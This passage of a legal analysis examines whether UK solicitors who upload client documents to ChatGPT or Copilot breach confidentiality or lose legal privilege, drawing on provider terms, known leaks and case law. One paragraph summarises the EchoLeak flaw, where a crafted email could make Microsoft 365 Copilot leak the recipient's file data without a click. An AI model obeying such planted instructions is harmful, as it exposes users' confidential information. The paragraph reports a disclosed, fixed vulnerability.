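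A business contract mainly adds a restriction on what the provider may do for its own benefit. OpenAI (2026) promises business customers that it will not train on their data by default. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the company handles personal data only on the customer's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. It must also bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality and report any data breach to the customer without undue delay. An earlier contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, expressly classed whatever a customer entered as confidential information. The solicitor with a personal account has no promise that OpenAI will act only on her instructions.

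Storage differs much less between consumer and business accounts. OpenAI tells customers in its training material that ChatGPT Business and Enterprise save chats until the user deletes them, and that an Enterprise customer can set a shorter period of at least 90 days. A letter in a law firm's Enterprise workspace may therefore be kept longer than one in a temporary chat on a free account. The law firm Goodwin reads UKUT 81 as separating tools that "retain and utilise" data from tools that do not. Use of the data distinguishes the tools reasonably well, but retention does not, because the business tools retain data too.

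Fields's practical rule has a similar problem. He describes Copilot's enterprise terms as barring the provider from keeping the data, training on it or letting a person see it, and he says lawyers should keep confidential material out of any tool whose provider reserves the right to show it to a human. Few business products would meet this standard. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's July 2026 wording on data that customers send through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Authorised employees may see this data to provide engineering support, investigate suspected abuse and comply with the law, and some specialist contractors may see it too. Anthropic also reserves the right to have people review data. Much specialist legal software runs on these two companies' models, so the rule, taken literally, could exclude the products the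 judges praised. It would be better to ask who may read the document, for what purpose and under what duty of secrecy.

Under any of these terms, disclosing a document to the authorities is narrower than publishing it. OpenAI's consumer policy lets the company share users' data to comply with the law, to prevent fraud or to protect its own rights, and also if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. OpenAI (2024) required the police and similar bodies to have a valid warrant or its equivalent before it released what a user had written, except in emergencies. It must also tell business customers about a binding law-enforcement request unless the law forbids it, which gives a law firm a chance to object.

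A chatbot provider's terms can change after a firm has checked them. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms on 28 May 2026 that lets a workspace's administrators view, export and delete its users' conversations. Previously, only the users could view them. This affects confidentiality within a law firm, where an administrator may have no legitimate reason to read a colleague's file. The change also lets OpenAI keep deleted chats for longer where this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

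Anthropic made a bigger change a fortnight later. Some businesses had contracts for "zero data retention", under which the provider discards prompts and answers. Since 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. Its staff cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can through a controlled process, for example after a filter has flagged something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

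Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. According to its *Covered Models*, the company offers eligible customers zero retention for a limited time while it introduces a system that lets them hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that in August OpenAI also previewed a safety monitoring method compatible with zero retention.

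Firms may also need to check where their data is stored and processed. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the UK among the places where business customers can store their data, but it lists only the United States and Europe as processing locations that eligible customers can choose. A firm that has promised a client to keep everything in the UK would need to ask about both storage and processing.

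### How chats have reached outsiders

None of the ordinary steps puts the solicitor's letter where a stranger could find it. But chats have reached strangers, and the clearest examples come from ChatGPT's sharing feature, which creates a web link to a conversation. In 2025 OpenAI added a box users could tick to make a shared chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. On 30 July 2025 the magazine Fast Company reported that a Google search brought up nearly 4,500 such conversations, some highly personal. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the results. By then a researcher had collected close to 100,000 shared chats, according to the news site 404 Media.

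Anyone on the internet could read those chats, but each user had created a link and then ticked the box, even if many did not understand what the box did. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had also listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because pressing "share" published the page without warning users. Some of the pages included files that users had uploaded. A solicitor who shared a Grok summary with one client could have made the Home Office letter public.

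Business versions can limit who can open a shared chat. According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, a link to a chat works only for members of the same workspace, and anyone else who opens it is sent to the ChatGPT home page.

Litigation is the second way a document can get out, and the user has no control over it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and it wanted users' chats as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced those articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. While the order lasted, users on personal plans could not rely on deleted chats disappearing after 30 days. VentureBeat reported that the order exempted Enterprise and Edu subscribers and API customers with zero retention, and that only a small number of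 OpenAI's legal and security staff could access the preserved data. OpenAI told users that the order did not affect their choices about training. Its duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' side a sample of 20 million consumer conversations, after removing information that identified the users. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The recipients are lawyers and experts whom a court order binds to secrecy, so this is far from publication, but they are strangers to the people who wrote the chats. If a solicitor's conversation fell within the sample, neither she nor her client would have had a say.

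The last route is training, which worried the judges who wrote the 2023 guidance. Models can reproduce parts of their training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from an early OpenAI model, including some people's names and contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues used about $200 of queries to extract more than 10,000 distinct pieces of training text from ChatGPT, which they confirmed by matching the output against text from the public web.

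The risk is real, but uploading a document is not equivalent to publishing it. For a stranger to obtain a client's letter this way, the solicitor would have to leave training on, OpenAI would have to select her chat, the model would have to memorise the letter, and the stranger would have to extract it and recognise it as genuine. Models memorise text far more readily when it appears many times in the training data, and a refusal letter to one person probably appears once. The Home Office's standard paragraphs, which it repeats in thousands of letters, are much more likely to be memorised, but they are also much less confidential. There seems to be no well-documented case in which ChatGPT gave one user a confidential document that another had uploaded.

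### Which Copilot the judges meant

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. The consumer version works with a personal Microsoft account. Copilot Chat comes with a work account and answers from the web and from whatever the user gives it. The full Microsoft 365 Copilot can also search the user's work emails and files.

The judges probably had in mind Copilot Chat, which they use through their judicial accounts. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* reports that a routine update had added it to all judicial devices. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes judges being trained to prepare cases with a restricted version of Copilot. An immigration judge may therefore think of Copilot as a secure work program, but a sole practitioner who follows paragraph 21 and opens Copilot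 with a personal account gets something much closer to personal ChatGPT.

The judges' version also sends documents to Microsoft's data centres. At the time of the hearings, the model that processed them generally came from OpenAI, so the tool the tribunal considered safe and the one it considered unsafe relied on technology from the same company. The main difference, as Fields argues, was the contract. Microsoft undertakes to handle a business customer's chats on the customer's behalf and not to use them to train the underlying models. It keeps the chats, under the customer's retention settings, so that users can return to them and administrators can search them. Paragraph 21 would have been more useful if it had specified those contractual undertakings instead of naming a brand.

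A contract can't prevent faults, and Copilot has had some. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker could have used a specially written email to make Copilot pass on information from the recipient's files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

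The second fault became public the same week the Upper Tribunal published UKUT 81. From January 2026, Copilot Chat had been summarising some emails labelled "confidential" in users' Sent and Drafts folders, even though their employers had set rules to stop it from processing them. Microsoft issued a fix and said that nobody had seen information they were not already entitled to see. If that is right, no email reached the public or even another employee. But the label would not have worked for a law firm that relied on it to keep a client's emails away from AI.

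### Whether "public domain" describes it

The solicitor's letter is "on the internet" only in the sense that it travels over the internet and ends up on computers connected to it, as does every email she sends through a cloud service. It is not normally "in the public domain" in the everyday sense, and probably not in the legal sense, which concerns how generally accessible the information has become. Neither the Home Office nor the client's persecutors could find the letter by searching the web.

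The judges were right to distinguish personal ChatGPT from a properly configured business version of Copilot, but the difference lies in what the provider has agreed to do with its copy of the document. Their sentence would be more accurate if it said that putting a client's document into a consumer AI tool gives the provider a readable copy, which it may store, show to some of its staff and contractors, disclose if legally compelled and, depending on the settings, use for training. The provider of an enterprise tool usually receives a copy too, but under a contract that limits those uses. The upload alone doesn't make the document public in either case, although a shared link, a security failure or a model reproducing a memorised passage might later do so.

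## Whether an upload breaches the duty of confidentiality

A lawyer can breach confidentiality without making anything public. The panel in UKUT 81 may therefore have been right that Mohammed's uploads breached the duty, even though it was probably wrong to say that they put his clients' letters in the public domain.

### The professional duty

Paragraph 6.3 of both the SRA's code for individual solicitors and its code for firms requires them to "keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential" unless the client consents or the law requires or permits disclosure. The Bar Standards Board's Handbook has a nearly identical rule for barristers but specifies that the client's consent must be informed. Immigration advisers must follow the IAA's Code of Standards. The Upper Tribunal quoted that code on misleading courts but cited no confidentiality rule from any code. As a practising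 solicitor, Mohammed was also subject to paragraph 6.3.

Paragraph 6.3 does not mention the public domain. A solicitor who discloses a client's affairs without permission breaks the rule, however few people receive the information.

The duty also covers what happens to the information afterwards. According to the SRA, a solicitor may not use a client's information without consent, or cause others to use it, except for the client's benefit. A solicitor who uploads an asylum refusal letter with ChatGPT's training setting left on may breach this rule, because OpenAI may then use the letter to improve a commercial product, which does not benefit the asylum seeker.

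The SRA takes this wider duty from *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), in which the House of Lords held a firm of accountants to the standard expected of solicitors. KPMG had helped Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a major lawsuit, and 168 of its staff had worked for him. It then agreed to trace missing money for Brunei's investment agency, partly against his interests. KPMG gave the new team separate rooms and computer servers, and its members swore that they held none of his confidential information. The judges still granted an injunction because KPMG could not show there was no risk of a leak. Lord Hope said that a solicitor must not only avoid deliberate disclosure but also make sure the former client is "not put at risk" of having the information used against him.

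*Bolkiah* makes it hard for a solicitor to argue that an upload was harmless because probably nobody read it. But the case does not make every small risk a breach, since OpenAI is not working for the client's opponent.

### The duty in equity and the meaning of public domain

A client can also sue. A lawyer's contract with a client normally includes an express or implied promise of secrecy, and a similar duty exists in equity, a body of judge-made rules that can apply where there is no contract. Megarry (1969) gave the usual test for the equitable duty in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, where the designer of a moped engine claimed that a manufacturer had used his ideas after their talks broke down without a contract. Megarry said the designer normally had to show that the information was confidential, that he had given it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence, and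 that the manufacturer had used it without permission and to his detriment.

A client's asylum file easily meets the first two requirements, and an upload without permission is an unauthorised use. Detriment is harder to show if nobody reads the letter. Megarry left open whether a claimant must always prove detriment, and so did Lord Goff nearly twenty years later. A client suing over an unread upload therefore couldn't be sure of winning and would probably recover little. The SRA can discipline a solicitor without proving harm to the client.

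In *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990), better known as the *Spycatcher* case or *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers (No 2)*, the government wanted to stop newspapers from reporting the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer. By the time of the trial, the book was on sale in the United States, more than a million copies were in circulation, and anyone in Britain who wanted one could get it. Lord Goff, one of the judges, said that information enters the public domain once it has become "so generally accessible" that a court can no longer treat it as confidential. A letter stored in one ChatGPT account, which a limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors might open, is far less accessible than that.

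In Lord Goff's view, the duty of confidentiality generally stops applying to information once it is in the public domain. The panel's premise could therefore hurt the clients it wanted to protect. If uploading the letter had put it in the public domain, the client might struggle to stop a newspaper or a hostile relative from repeating its contents. Lord Goff even doubted whether someone who publishes a secret in breach of confidence remains bound to keep it, because the information is no longer secret.

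A well-drafted contract deals with that last problem. In *Mex Group Worldwide Limited v Adam Duthie & Anor*, Kerr (2025) quoted a confidentiality clause, which he called "fairly standard", from an agreement for a solicitor's services. The clause exempted information in the public domain, unless the solicitor's own unauthorised disclosure had put it there.

Courts also protect personal information more strongly than trade or state secrets. Press Gazette quotes Mr Justice Tugendhat in *Green Corns* as saying that a court dealing with personal information cannot consider only whether it is generally accessible. So even if a solicitor shared a chat by web link and it appeared in a Google search, a client whose account of being tortured was in the chat might still be able to prevent further publication.

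### Disclosure to a single company

A shorter argument for a breach is that the solicitor gave the client's information to an outside company when neither the client nor the law had authorised it. This argument does not depend on whether the letter reached the public.

The SRA has punished firms for disclosures that never reached the public. According to its guidance on confidentiality, a firm received a large fine in 2018 for showing another law firm, which was considering buying it, unredacted documents from over 7,000 client files without the clients' knowledge or consent. The prospective buyer was also fined, even though it had its own professional duty of secrecy. The first firm was trying to sell itself, whereas Mohammed was trying to help clients understand their letters, but that difference probably affects the penalty more than whether there was a breach.

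Information can also stay confidential after an outsider has read it. Chambers, the legal directory, describes a case in which a man in litigation with a law firm's clients asked the firm for personal data. The firm mistakenly sent him 3,300 documents, many about people unconnected with him. He used some of them and appears to have sought press coverage. The judge ordered him to hand over the documents, delete his copies and not use what he had learned. If the court could still protect those documents, it could surely protect a letter in a chatbot account.

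The SRA now says that uploading a confidential client document to ChatGPT "will likely breach" confidentiality, which seems about right. OpenAI normally keeps a copy that some of its staff may open, and giving a company a document that it may read looks like disclosure, even if nobody reads it. The solicitor's best argument is that she disclosed the letter to no one, because software processed it and nobody read it. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI discarded the text immediately. No English court appears to have decided the point.

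### Typists, translators and cloud hosts

This argument seems to make ordinary law firm practices breaches too. Firms send dictation to typing agencies and witness statements to translators, and they keep whole files on other companies' servers. Solicitors Journal's *Wildcard regulators* points out that clerks had access to clients' information long before computers, and that IT consultants can in theory see everything on a firm's system. It is fair to ask why an unread copy on OpenAI's servers would be a breach when one on Microsoft's is not.

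The regulator dealt with this problem long before chatbots, when firms outsourced their typing, telephone calls or photocopying. Finlyson's *Managing the risks of outsourcing, part 2* quotes guidance to the 2007 code under which a firm had to be satisfied that the provider could keep clients' information confidential. This normally meant getting a confidentiality undertaking and checking that the provider kept to it. Under the guidance, a firm "might have implied consent" to use such services, but it was prudent to tell clients about them in the client care letter, which sets out the terms on which the firm acts.

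Later guidance put more weight on the client's agreement. New Law Journal's *Third party access* (2015) reports that firms might need permission before sharing information with outside services such as translators. Legal Futures' *SRA warns firms of confidentiality risk from law firm M&A* reports that the regulator expected firms to be able to show that they had weighed the risks and that clients had agreed to how their information was stored.

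Ordinary outsourcing is therefore lawful because the client has agreed to it, at least implicitly, and the firm has checked the provider and bound it to secrecy. An asylum seeker who speaks only Tigrinya expects her solicitor to use an interpreter, but she probably doesn't expect him to paste her refusal letter into his own ChatGPT account. The table compares the arrangements.

| | Typist, translator or cloud host on business terms | Enterprise AI tool | Consumer chatbot |
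|---|---|---|---|
| **Client's permission** | Often implied, but safer in writing | Safer in writing, since clients may not expect it | Hard to imply |
| **Promise of secrecy to the firm** | Yes, if the firm has asked for one | Usually in the contract | Usually only the provider's general terms and privacy policy |
| **Use for the provider's own purposes** | Normally none beyond running the service | Limited by contract | May include training, depending on the settings |
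| **Checks by the firm** | Can question the provider and negotiate terms | Can review the contract and control some settings | Can read the standard terms and change a few settings |

Fields reaches much the same conclusion by different reasoning. He writes that "processing under binding confidentiality is not disclosure", so on his view a firm with a proper cloud contract has disclosed nothing. The older guidance treats the same arrangement as a disclosure that the client has impliedly accepted. Both explain why using a cloud host does not breach confidentiality, but neither applies very well to a consumer chatbot.

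A solicitor can reduce the risk by turning off training and using a temporary chat. For some documents, this may be no riskier in practice than using a cloud account. But OpenAI has not promised to act only on the solicitor's instructions, and the client has not agreed to the upload, so the settings probably make the breach less serious without preventing it.

The same reasoning applies to some older practices, such as a sole practitioner storing client files in a free personal cloud account without ever reading its terms. This is not compliant merely because plenty of lawyers have probably done it without being disciplined.

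A client would be unwise to rely on equity to bind OpenAI directly where its published terms leave gaps. Lord Goff said that a duty can arise when someone has notice that information is confidential, even without any earlier relationship, as when a passer-by picks up a private diary in the street. An OpenAI reviewer who opened a Home Office refusal letter would almost certainly realise that it was confidential. But OpenAI may have a defence based on *Primary Group UK Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland plc* (2014). In that case, the bank had passed confidential reports to people at another company, RBSI, who were entitled to assume that senior bankers were respecting their own duty of confidentiality. OpenAI could likewise say that it assumed the solicitor had permission to share the letter on OpenAI's terms.

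### Four uploads

Suppose a solicitor drafts an email telling an asylum seeker, by name, that the Home Office refused her claim because she gave two different dates for her arrest, and that this will make an appeal difficult. The solicitor then pastes the email into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for simpler English. This is almost certainly a breach, because OpenAI now holds the client's identity, part of her history and the solicitor's opinion of her case without her consent. The solicitor's intention to help her is not one of the exceptions in paragraph 6.3.

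If the solicitor removes the names first, whether the upload breaches confidentiality depends on what is left. The closest English authority is a 1999 Court of Appeal decision about a company called Source Informatics, which wanted pharmacists to supply details of what doctors prescribed, without the patients' names, so that it could sell the information to drug manufacturers. The Department of Health thought this would breach patients' confidence. The court disagreed, because nobody could identify the patients from the data.

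An asylum claim is harder to anonymise than a prescription record, because it tells the client's life story, while the record contains a doctor's name, a drug and a quantity. Suppose the solicitor removes the client's name from the email, but it still says that she is a nurse, that she treated injured protesters at a named hospital, and that the police arrested her there on 4 March. Her former colleagues and the police would recognise her, so the upload is still a breach. If the solicitor cuts the email down to a request for a plain explanation of why inconsistent dates can damage a claim, there is probably no breach, because nobody could connect it with her.

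Removing names can also fail to hide the client's identity. Her name may remain in the file name, or under a black box that covers the words in a PDF without deleting them. A Home Office reference number may lead back to her, and the same ChatGPT account may contain an earlier chat that names her. Finlyson warns that even information "capable of indicating that the firm acts for a particular client" needs protection, so a solicitor with one well-known client in a small field has to be especially careful. The SRA does not treat redaction as a substitute for permission where the files still contain client information. When one firm wants to inspect another's files before a merger, the SRA expects the firm holding the files to get its clients' consent and also to remove anything confidential that the inspecting firm does not need.

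Mohammed admitted uploading the Home Office decision letter. The duty of confidentiality covers information from any source, so it applies to the letter even though a government department wrote it and already has a copy. Information does not become public just because the client's opponent knows it. The letter usually sets out the client's account in detail, alongside the official's reasons for disbelieving it. Uploading the whole letter without consent is a breach, and blanking out the name and date of birth will rarely prevent one.

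Some of the letter may be harmless to upload, though. Megarry said that when information is partly public and partly private, the recipient must separate the two. A refusal letter often contains standard paragraphs about the legal test for asylum, or quotations from published reports on the client's country. A solicitor could copy one of these passages into ChatGPT and ask what it means without disclosing anything about the client.

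A general legal question raises no confidentiality problem. For example, a solicitor might ask what an asylum seeker must show to prove that her own state cannot protect her, which would be the same question for thousands of people. The question stops being general once the solicitor adds facts about the client to get a better answer, such as her village or her brother's job. Even a general question carries the separate risk that the answer may cite an invented case, and Mohammed's invented *Horleston* case was supposedly an authority on state protection.

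### What a client would have to agree to

Paragraph 6.3 allows disclosure if the client consents, and it contains no exception for chatbots. A client who understood what would happen to her documents could therefore authorise her solicitor to upload them to a personal ChatGPT account.

Obtaining real consent is difficult because the SRA expects the client to know who will receive the information, when and for what purpose. Its practical test is whether the client, if asked later, would say that she had agreed to this disclosure for this purpose, or would be surprised or confused. A standard term saying that the firm "may use technology providers" would fail that test for an upload to a consumer chatbot. Under the guidance on mergers, a similar clause can cover limited details, such as a client's identity and the general type of work, if the client's consent is informed. The firm is expected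 to ask specifically about disclosing more detailed information.

For the refusal letter, the solicitor would need to explain to his client that an American company will receive a readable copy and may store it abroad, that some of its staff and contractors may read it, and that a court could order the company to produce it. He should say whether the company may use the letter for training and how far deletion works. He should also tell her that the Upper Tribunal has said an upload like this waives legal privilege, even though that view is disputed, because losing privilege could harm her more than an OpenAI employee reading the letter. He has to explain all of this in a language she understands. The panel noted that immigration clients can be "particularly vulnerable", and a frightened client may agree to whatever her lawyer suggests.

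The SRA tells solicitors to consider, before seeking a client's consent, whether they could achieve the purpose in another way and whether asking could harm the client's interests. A solicitor who wants a summary of a six-page letter could write it himself or use an enterprise tool with suitable terms. It is hard to see why a well-advised client would accept the extra risk just to save him half an hour or the cost of a subscription. The case for consent might be stronger if a client who already uses ChatGPT asks her solicitor to put a short, innocuous letter through it to help her understand it.

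A client's consent covers only her own confidential information. If the file contains her husband's medical report, the solicitor may owe him a separate duty in equity, because the solicitor can see that the report is confidential. He would need to agree too, or the solicitor would have to leave the report out of the upload.

Consent also has to come before the upload. Mohammed told the panel that he would inform his clients of what he had done. That was right, and some of them may not have minded, but he had already disclosed their letters without permission.

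## Whether an upload ends legal privilege

The judges in UKUT 81 treated a single upload as both breaching confidentiality and ending privilege. The lawyer has to answer for the breach, but the client suffers if privilege ends, because an opponent may then be able to read the lawyer's advice. The judges were probably wrong about privilege, at least as a general rule. Even so, a client whose solicitor has pasted advice into ChatGPT can't be confident of keeping that advice from the other side.

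### The tests for privilege

The modern tests for privilege come largely from the House of Lords' decision in *Three Rivers District Council and Others* (2004), a case about the collapse of the bank BCCI in 1991. More than 6,000 people who said they had deposited money with BCCI sued the Bank of England, which had supervised it. They wanted to see communications between the Bank and its lawyers during an official inquiry into the collapse. The House of Lords held that advice on how to present the Bank's case to the inquiry was privileged, reversing the Court of Appeal.

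Legal advice privilege applies only to confidential communications between lawyer and client made to seek or give legal advice. Legal advice includes advice on what the client should sensibly do in a legal setting, so an email explaining a refusal and recommending an appeal easily qualifies. Lord Scott, who gave the first opinion, regarded confidentiality as essential but not sufficient. For example, a client's bank statement is confidential, but she can't withhold it from a court just because she gave her solicitor a copy.

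Litigation privilege can also cover communications with outsiders, such as an expert or a witness, but Lord Carswell limited it to those made for the sole or dominant purpose of adversarial litigation, whether under way or contemplated. The Bank of England did not claim this privilege because the inquiry was investigating what had happened, not deciding between two sides. A Home Office official's consideration of an asylum application is probably not adversarial either, but an appeal against a refusal is.

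Judges apply the dominant purpose test quite strictly. Pinsent Masons describes a dispute in which Sotheby's wanted to withhold its correspondence with two experts. Mr Justice Teare had "no doubt" that Sotheby's was contemplating litigation when it consulted them. But Sotheby's also had to decide whether to cancel a sale, and it failed to show that litigation was the main reason for the correspondence.

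Confidentiality is less prominent in the definition of litigation privilege. Lord Scott's short definition covers all documents created for the purposes of litigation and does not mention confidentiality. Osborne Clarke writes only that it is "generally understood" to be a requirement. A court would very likely agree, since it would be strange to let someone withhold a document they had already published.

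The communication also has to stay confidential. In the High Court case *Forsters LLP v Zia Uddin* (2025), deputy judge Guy Vassall-Adams KC said that publicity can end privilege, depending on how the information got out and how far it spread. He called this "an acutely fact-sensitive question", whereas the tribunal's remark about uploads applies regardless of the facts.

### Which of Mohammed's documents were privileged

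The emails that Mohammed drafted to explain Home Office decisions to clients were probably privileged, because telling a client why she has been refused and what she can do about it is ordinary legal advice. He seems to have uploaded drafts, but that makes little difference. Osborne Clarke describes a "working papers" rule, under which legal advice privilege covers what a lawyer prepares while advising a client, even if the client never sees it. The rule is not entirely settled, and some case law suggests that it protects only papers that reveal the nature of the advice, but a draft of the advice clearly does that.

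Mohammed's professional status complicates this a little. In 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend the common law privilege to advisers outside the legal profession, such as tax accountants, as Sir Colin Birss recalled in his speech on privilege, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. Mohammed wrote the emails as an immigration adviser, but he was also a practising solicitor. That would probably be enough to protect his clients, though the judges did not discuss it. Someone whose immigration adviser is not a lawyer may have no legal advice privilege to lose. Litigation privilege could still cover preparations for an appeal, because it does not depend on the adviser's profession.

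The Home Office's decision letters are confidential but probably not privileged. The client's opponent wrote them, and they are neither communications between lawyer and client nor documents that the client's side created for litigation. The judges wrote in paragraph 21 that uploading "decision letters from the Home Office" waives privilege, but there was probably none to waive. Even if there were, the Home Office would gain nothing from the waiver, since it already has the letters.

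ChatGPT's replies are additional documents, but if the original email was privileged, an improved version of it should be too. CMS's *The ripple effect of Three Rivers* describes a case in which a client passed summaries and extracts of its lawyers' advice to a third party. The claimant argued that these were not privileged because they had not passed between lawyer and client. The judge disagreed, reasoning that a record of a privileged communication is as privileged as the communication itself.

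| Document | Confidential before the upload? | Privileged before the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft email explaining a decision** | Yes | Probably, as legal advice |
| **Home Office decision letter** | Yes | No |

| ChatGPT's reply | Status if the upload did not end confidentiality |
|---|---|
| **Improved version of the email** | Probably privileged, like the original |
| **Summary of the decision letter** | Arguable; stronger if the lawyer made it to advise the client, weaker if it only repeats the letter |

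So the remark about privilege concerns the emails. It would also apply to many documents that Mohammed is not known to have uploaded, such as a barrister's opinion or a draft witness statement.

### Waiver and loss of confidentiality

The judges said that a lawyer who uploads a document "waives" privilege because the document is then in the public domain. This conflates waiver with loss of confidentiality, which are two different ways privilege can end. Waiver is an act by the client or by someone with authority to act for the client. A document can lose its confidentiality through the act of someone without that authority, such as a thief who publishes it.

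Most disputes about waiver concern what a party has told a court. In the High Court's *Paul Clements v Adam Frisby* (2022), a businessman claimed that a fashion company had been his idea. To explain why he had taken so long to sue, he said in a witness statement that his solicitors had not thought the business looked valuable. The defendant argued that by saying this, the businessman had waived privilege in their advice. Judge Cawson took his principles from an earlier decision by Mr Justice Waksman, who called privilege a fundamental right of the client and said that courts must carefully control its loss through waiver.

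In an example Waksman gave, someone who tells the court "My solicitor gave me detailed advice" and then says that they signed a contract the next day has not waived privilege. They would waive it by saying that they signed *because of* the advice, since they would then be relying on it. The rule exists because it would be unfair to let a party show the judge the helpful part of some advice and hide the rest. A solicitor who asks ChatGPT to improve an email has not shown the judge anything, so this reason for finding a waiver doesn't apply.

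It would not be enough for the solicitor to say he never meant to waive privilege. CMS's *Purpose, not labelling is key to determining whether privilege has been waived* (2020) explains that courts look at the objective circumstances rather than the parties' private intentions. Heading a ChatGPT prompt "privileged, no waiver intended" would therefore do little by itself to preserve privilege.

The client can waive privilege, but Mohammed's clients did not know about the uploads. A solicitor's waiver can still sometimes bind a client who has not agreed. The judge in *Forsters* quoted a Court of Appeal decision, *Fayed*, under which a party to litigation gives their solicitor apparent authority to waive privilege in relevant documents. If the solicitor lets the other side inspect a privileged letter, the other side can generally assume that the client has agreed.

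That rule protects an opponent who has received a document and has good reason to think they may use it. It is hard to apply to an upload, because the Home Office has not received the document or relied on anything the solicitor did. OpenAI has received it, but is not a party to the litigation and has no interest in whether the client is giving up a right against the Home Office.

The tribunal's conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about lost confidentiality, because confidentiality can be lost without anyone's consent. Peter Lee reasons this way in the Law Gazette, writing that if the document really is in the public domain, the "confidentiality limb of privilege falls away". In his example, a company's lawyer emails advice to several colleagues, and one of them forwards it to a personal account and pastes it into a public chatbot to prepare a briefing for managers. That colleague may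 have no authority to waive the company's privilege, but could still damage the confidentiality it depends on.

In a High Court decision reported by Mondaq, the judge refused claimants' request for a privileged note, partly because information can lose its confidentiality without the document that contains it necessarily doing so. The claimants had argued only that the note was no longer confidential, not that the other side had waived privilege by using it in the proceedings. On that reasoning, a solicitor's email calling a claim weak might still be privileged even if a newspaper had reported the solicitor's view.

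### The case for the tribunal's view

The best argument for the tribunal is that the solicitor has lost control of the document. Birketts' *Using AI and the risk of waiving legal privilege* describes the principle as one about sharing advice with a third party where it is "no longer controlled or protected". A solicitor with a personal ChatGPT account can't negotiate the terms, can't stop OpenAI's reviewers from opening a chat, and may not know whether the company has used it for training. A judge might reasonably doubt that advice shared on those terms is still confidential.

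DLA Piper (2026) expects inputs to the free versions of popular chatbots to be treated as probably not confidential, as a New York judge treated them in *Heppner*. It notes that some providers warn that they may disclose chats to third parties, including government authorities. A lawyer who accepts such terms will find it awkward to argue later that the provider promised secrecy.

A simple rule that any upload to a consumer AI tool ends privilege would also have advantages. Consumer settings change, companies revise their terms, and few lawyers record which settings they were using when they uploaded a document. If privilege depended on such details, the parties might spend more on arguing about them than about the case itself. A simple rule would be easy to apply and would push lawyers towards more secure tools.

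Osborne Clarke suggests modelling such a rule on patent law, where information becomes public once even one person who is free to use it receives it. Under this approach, advice becomes public if a solicitor shares it with an AI developer without restricting what the developer may do with it.

This analogy is weaker than it looks because patent law makes an exception for information passed on in confidence. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI was free to use the email as it liked, which depends on the terms and settings that the rule was supposed to make irrelevant. OpenAI has wide freedom if the solicitor has left training on, but much less if he has turned it off, because the company has then said it will not train on the chat, and data protection law limits other uses.

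The two bodies of law also have different purposes. Patent law refuses a monopoly over something the public already has. Privilege exists so that people can speak openly to their lawyers. Birss gave a version of this reason in his speech, saying that it is fair to treat ignorance of the law as no excuse only if everyone can find out what the law is. Willink argues in *Three Rivers*, an article about the House of Lords' decision, that the strength of the policy behind privilege determines where its limits fall. It is hard to see how letting the Home Office read a client's legal advice because her solicitor used ChatGPT to improve the grammar would serve that policy.

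Certainty is also partly a reason to keep privilege after an upload. A client who tells her solicitor something damaging needs to know that it will stay between them, and she can't know that if her protection depends on which app the solicitor later uses. A court could deter careless lawyers without harming the client by referring them to their regulator.

### Sharing advice without losing privilege

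English courts have long accepted that a client can show legal advice to one person and keep it from another, so privilege does not end whenever an outsider reads a document. If it did, the tribunal would be right about many uploads.

In 1997, the Court of Appeal held in *City of Gotha v Sotheby's and Another* that giving up privilege for a limited purpose did not mean giving it up generally. The court approved a textbook example about someone who shows a privileged document to six friends. If one of them sues him, he can't claim privilege against that friend, because the document is not confidential between the two of them. He can still claim it against everyone else. Applied to ChatGPT, this would mean a client might struggle to assert privilege against OpenAI, but not necessarily against the Home Office.

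In *Gotha*, however, the people who shared the document expected it to go no further. A solicitor who uploads a document to ChatGPT usually doesn't ask for a promise that it will stay confidential. The Court of Appeal considered a document shared without express limits in *Berezovsky v Hine* (2011). Boris Berezovsky, a Russian businessman, had given draft witness statements to Badri Patarkatsishvili without spelling out what Patarkatsishvili could do with them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal on limited waiver of privilege* (2011) explains that the court still found only a very limited waiver, because the statements were obviously sensitive, the two men were allies, and neither would have expected Patarkatsishvili to use them in Berezovsky's litigation against Roman Abramovich.

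A client could therefore argue that her solicitor shared the email with OpenAI only so that its software could improve the wording, and that this limit was obvious though unstated. This is a decent argument, but unlike Patarkatsishvili, OpenAI was not her ally and had no personal reason to protect her, and its published terms reserved uses beyond her solicitor's request. Still, she only has to show that nobody looking at the upload objectively would think she was giving the Home Office permission to read the email, even if OpenAI could do other things with it.

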